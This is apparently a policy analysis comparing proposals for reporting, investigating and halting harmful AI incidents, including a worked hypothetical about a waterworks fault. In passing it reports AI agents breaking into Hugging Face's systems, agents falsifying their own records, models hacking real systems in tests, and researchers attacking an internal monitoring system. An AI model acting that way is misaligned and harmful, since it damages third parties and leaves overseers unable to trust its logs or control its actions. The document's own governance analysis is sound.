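Most proposals for AI incidents would require developers to report more, sooner or to more people, whereas the EU's new GDPR deadlines apply to regulators. Better reporting shortens the transmission delay, but with Vioxx, the Fiat cars and Instagram, most of the time was spent deciding what to do about evidence that had already arrived.

### Faster and wider reports

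In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes an American law limited to threats such as bioweapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model poses no such threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate efforts to contain it. The agency could later investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

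The definition is the best part of the proposal, because it settles many arguments about what is reportable before anything goes wrong. It also covers near misses, an idea Ortega borrows from other dangerous industries. American laboratories, for example, must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. A developer could still write a short case with few claims to limit what it must report. Ortega tentatively suggests that the agency review each case before release.

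If this law had covered OpenAI's tests, the company would probably have had to report its responders' 27 June findings by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, and OpenAI never meant to release the one that did most of the damage. The 24 hours also start only when the developer discovers an incident, and Ortega does not say how hard a developer must look. If they had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the deadline would have saved about a day. Some reports made this quickly will be wrong, because 24 hours is seldom enough to establish a cause.

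Arnold and Llerena would require reports on many more events, including anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking skill or a security failure. The requirement would cover unreleased models, and an agency could revise the list as it learned more. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May would easily have qualified.

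Arnold and Llerena think that only the most severe incidents need a rapid report, and that slower timelines may be enough for events like the Hugging Face break-in. This would spare engineers paperwork during an emergency, but early signs might have been reported too late to act on. For instance, a quarterly report covering May and June could have arrived after the agents attacked.

They also want agencies to pass reports on to other parts of government, close allies and companies that may be vulnerable. That would address failures like the one in Massachusetts, where the pharmacy board did not pass on Colorado's complaint about NECC. To protect developers that report honestly, they would allow anonymous or aggregated reports. But anonymity can make reports harder to act on. When the Joint Research Centre identified its diesel cars only by letters, national authorities could not tell which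 approvals to question.

More incident reports would also require more people to read them. The AI Office's small safety team could not investigate every strange result from every developer's tests. Near Reagan airport, the FAA collected thousands of warnings, but nobody routinely added them up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats what happens after a report as a separate design choice.

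The developers make much the same point in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants narrow, precise reporting duties and voluntary channels for near misses and early signs. It also warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so creates a legal duty to report. The members have an obvious interest in narrow duties because they would have to do the reporting, but the warning about too many reports is still sound.

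In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. This could considerably shorten the time such information takes to pass between developers. Axios reports that Meta's models, like Anthropic's, had hacked real systems during tests, so three members had much the same problem. An early, frank account of one escape might have led the others to check their own test networks. The forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples.

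Hugging Face and xAI are not members, so the agreement would not have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker or given anyone a way to restrain Grok. The forum is still exploring what to share with governments, so for now the arrangement protects confidentiality partly by excluding the bodies with legal power to act.

### Plans made before the incident

A report to one government may not reach the others that need it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing law excludes the field, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of incident are then reported straight to other countries, before harm is proved: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's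 weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

For all other incidents, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a pattern, what kind of harm it did and how severe that harm was. The assessor also considers whether containing it requires action by several countries, whether it did permanent damage with effects abroad, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that others share. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

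The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. Grok's images show why the question about patterns is useful. A single image might score two or three on the five-point severity scale, too low to escalate, but the large number of images taken together qualified. The paper acknowledges that the case did not reach the threshold of level four in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the decision to escalate it depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

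The criteria exclude one troubling case, a school shooting, because AI did not cause it. Allegedly, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the shooter beforehand and the company did not alert the authorities. If so, OpenAI had a warning that the authorities had the power to act on, and this is exactly the situation that requires a rule about passing on warnings.

The criteria would help alerts pass between countries faster, but they don't determine who must act once an alert arrives. They also work only if someone has the evidence. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists detected some state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems. The criteria would also produce false alarms, because people in many countries use the same hosted model, so almost any persistent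 fault in it will seem to need international coordination.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) addresses the decision delay. Under its proposal, a public authority would keep a registry of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organization would then do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and hold exercises. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

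Mengesha draws part of the argument from climate cooperation experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the danger threshold lay, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster. Mengesha expects AI developers and governments to hesitate in the same way unless each can see what the others intend to do.

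An exercise of this kind might have exposed the problem with ABLV's Luxembourg subsidiary, because somebody would have asked what happens if the ECB declares a bank failing and the national court disagrees. Countries that planned to block Grok could also have agreed in advance on the terms for restoring access. But the registry would do little to help detect incidents. OpenAI could have filed an excellent plan and its on-call staff might still not have connected it with the messages they saw in June.

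Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they have no intention or capacity to carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Some plans would also reveal weaknesses to attackers or rivals, so access might be limited to the participants and the coordinating authority. A trigger fixed in advance could also set off a response when it would be better to wait.

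Mengesha is pessimistic about international agreement because rival states don't trust one another enough to share their thresholds and vulnerabilities. The paper therefore recommends starting with national registries, pairs of friendly countries or single industries, and keeping their procedures compatible. The British government is aiming for a larger agreement. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

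The compact is still a goal for negotiations, so nobody can calculate how many days it would save. A promise to disclose incidents could help countries such as Indonesia, which belongs to the G20 but has no equivalent of the AI Office. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* could supply the format for these reports, since it has 29 common criteria that each country can adapt to its own law. Disclosure alone would not give anyone the authority to stop a model. Reports on unrepaired faults would also be risky to circulate among governments that spy on each other. If every member has to agree, the terms will be limited to what the most reluctant member accepts.

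### An investigator with guaranteed access

On 28 July 2026, the day before its investigators arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents in which AI agents act against human intentions. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, developers would log these incidents, and independent researchers would lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

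METR and Redwood could not run OpenAI's unreleased model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what else the model would have done.

Rep. Casar complains in a letter published by his office that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not include the logs he had asked for. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body with its own experts and the power to compel documents and testimony. They argue that no government agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise for this.

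An investigative body with compulsory access would mainly reduce information loss and blame-shifting. It could have established who at OpenAI knew what in May, which METR was never asked to find out. Its investigators also wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. However, developers would have to trust the body with trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and they might write less down if they expected investigators to read it.

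An investigator may not make anyone act sooner. The NTSB has compulsory access and great expertise, but it has been asking the FAA to act on one piece of cockpit equipment since 2008. Inspections before an accident may save more time. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

### Powers to stop a model

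None of these proposals would let a country stop a hosted model on its own territory while another authority deliberated. Such an emergency power under the AI Act could follow Article 66 of the GDPR. A national authority could order a developer to restrict a model in the authority's country for up to three months, and the Commission would have a fixed time to extend the order across the EU or let it lapse.

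Temporary national restrictions would shorten the decision delay for local users, as Norway's ban on Meta's advertising and the groundings of the 737 MAX did. Users elsewhere would remain unprotected until their own authorities acted. False alarms would be more common with 27 authorities able to act, and a government could use the power before an election to block a model whose output embarrassed it. Automatic expiry after three months would limit that danger but not remove it, since most election campaigns are shorter than that. An authority's evidence could also be as incomplete as foreign regulators' knowledge of the MAX after the first crash.

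The opposite approach is to give one authority the power to stop a model everywhere. Some American lawmakers have proposed a Kill Switch Act, which would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to a report on Rep. Lieu's website. A separate bipartisan bill from six House members would require independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to audit the security of the most powerful models.

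Most of the leading developers are American, so a US order to halt a hosted model could protect users on every continent within hours. It could also cut off hospitals and businesses worldwide by mistake or because a president disliked the company. Foreign bodies would still have to persuade US officials that their evidence was serious. Central authority also does not guarantee speed. The FAA had more information about the Boeing 737 MAX than any other regulator and was among the last to ground it.

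### An invented incident, counted in days

Suppose Denmark's cybersecurity centre finds that a hosted model run from California will help users shut down the pumps at a waterworks if they phrase the request in a certain way. The centre saves its conversations with the model and, on day 3, tells the developer and the Danish authority that deals with the AI Office. The developer confirms the result but thinks the danger is exaggerated and declines to restrict the model, so only a binding order can now change what users get.

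| Step under the rules of December 2026 | Legal deadline | Assumed day |
|---|---|---|
| The centre tells the developer and the Danish authority | None | 3 |
| The Danish authority asks the Commission to act | None | 7 |
| The AI Office asks the developer for information | None | 10 |
| The developer answers | Set by the Commission; two weeks here | 24 |
| The AI Office consults the AI Board and tests the model | None | 38 |
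| The Commission orders interim measures | None | 42 |

These timings are fairly optimistic guesses. The same steps could take a year without anyone missing a legal deadline. The developer would probably not have to file a report, because nobody has been harmed yet.

The Commission could issue the order sooner, on about day 11, if it accepted the saved conversations as prima facie evidence that the developer had managed its risks badly. It could then skip the information request and its own tests. If the Danish authority had instead reported a fault in the developer's own chatbot, the AI Office could take four months just to say whether it would use its powers.

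Ortega's proposal would require the developer to notify the American agency by day 4, since the finding weakens any claim that the model cannot help people attack infrastructure. The agency could warn American waterworks the same day, which might do more good than any order. But Ortega does not spell out a power to make the developer restrict its model during containment. The binding instructions come after an investigation of the cause, which the agency begins 20 days after the report in Ortega's hypothetical example. On that timeline, the investigation here would begin on day 24, with no deadline for finishing. The resulting changes to the model could at least benefit users worldwide.

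A local emergency power would produce a binding order much sooner. The Danish authority could act on day 4. If it immediately asked the Commission to extend the order, and the Commission had two weeks to do so, as the EDPB has under the GDPR, the EU-wide order would come by day 18. If the Commission took as long as the EDPB did in the Norwegian case, the order would come on day 35.

The Danish order would do almost nothing to protect Danish waterworks, because an attacker could use the model from another country. Territorial powers work best when the people in danger are the model's own users, as with the wrong painkiller dose. When a user in one country can harm people in another, the model has to be changed everywhere, which requires action by the developer or the government that controls it. An authority like the one in the Kill Switch Act would therefore protect the waterworks most effectively,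 provided that someone in Washington received the Danish evidence and believed it.

### Where the older cases are poor guides

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days. Procedures modelled on type approval or data protection would have been too slow to allow a response before it ended. Banking law has short enough deadlines, but meeting them depends on preparation, and nobody had prepared for this attack.

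Some AI harms develop slowly, though, and the older cases may be better guides to those than Hugging Face. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem doesn't begin with a single event, so there is no clear detection date to count from. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people would have been just as ill without ChatGPT. Regulators faced a similar difficulty with Vioxx, because heart attacks are common among people who never took it.

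Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance, where firms track fraud losses and issue an alert when the losses exceed an agreed level. Developers would continuously measure signs of psychological harm and report an abnormal rise. They would first need common definitions, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

Evidence is also harder to obtain than in the older cases. A university could put instruments in a Volkswagen without the company's permission. Outsiders can question a hosted model, but they cannot see what it told other users or what its agents did inside the company. Gomez and colleagues call this a "detection asymmetry", since developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Even the developers' records may be unreliable, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own. METR has since urged companies to protect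 the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

Approval systems for cars, drugs and aircraft mainly cover products that a company wants to sell or put into service. A frontier model can do damage during testing, or when its developer never intends to sell it. The laboratory rules that Ortega cites fit these cases much better, because they apply when an organism escapes, whether or not anyone planned to market it. Ortega's main proposal nonetheless excludes internal use, the case most comparable to those the laboratory rules cover.

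Models with downloadable weights fit the older cases worst. A drug recall misses some bottles, but those eventually run out or expire, while a file can be copied indefinitely. Grounding an aircraft works because airlines are few and easy to find. Ortega leaves open how the proposal would apply to these models, but suggests that whoever hosts one could be responsible for reporting incidents. That might work for a large cloud company, but it would not work for someone running a copy at home. If the Danish centre had found its fault in a downloaded model, an order to the developer could have stopped new official downloads, but the waterworks would still have had to protect their pumps against the copies already in circulation.
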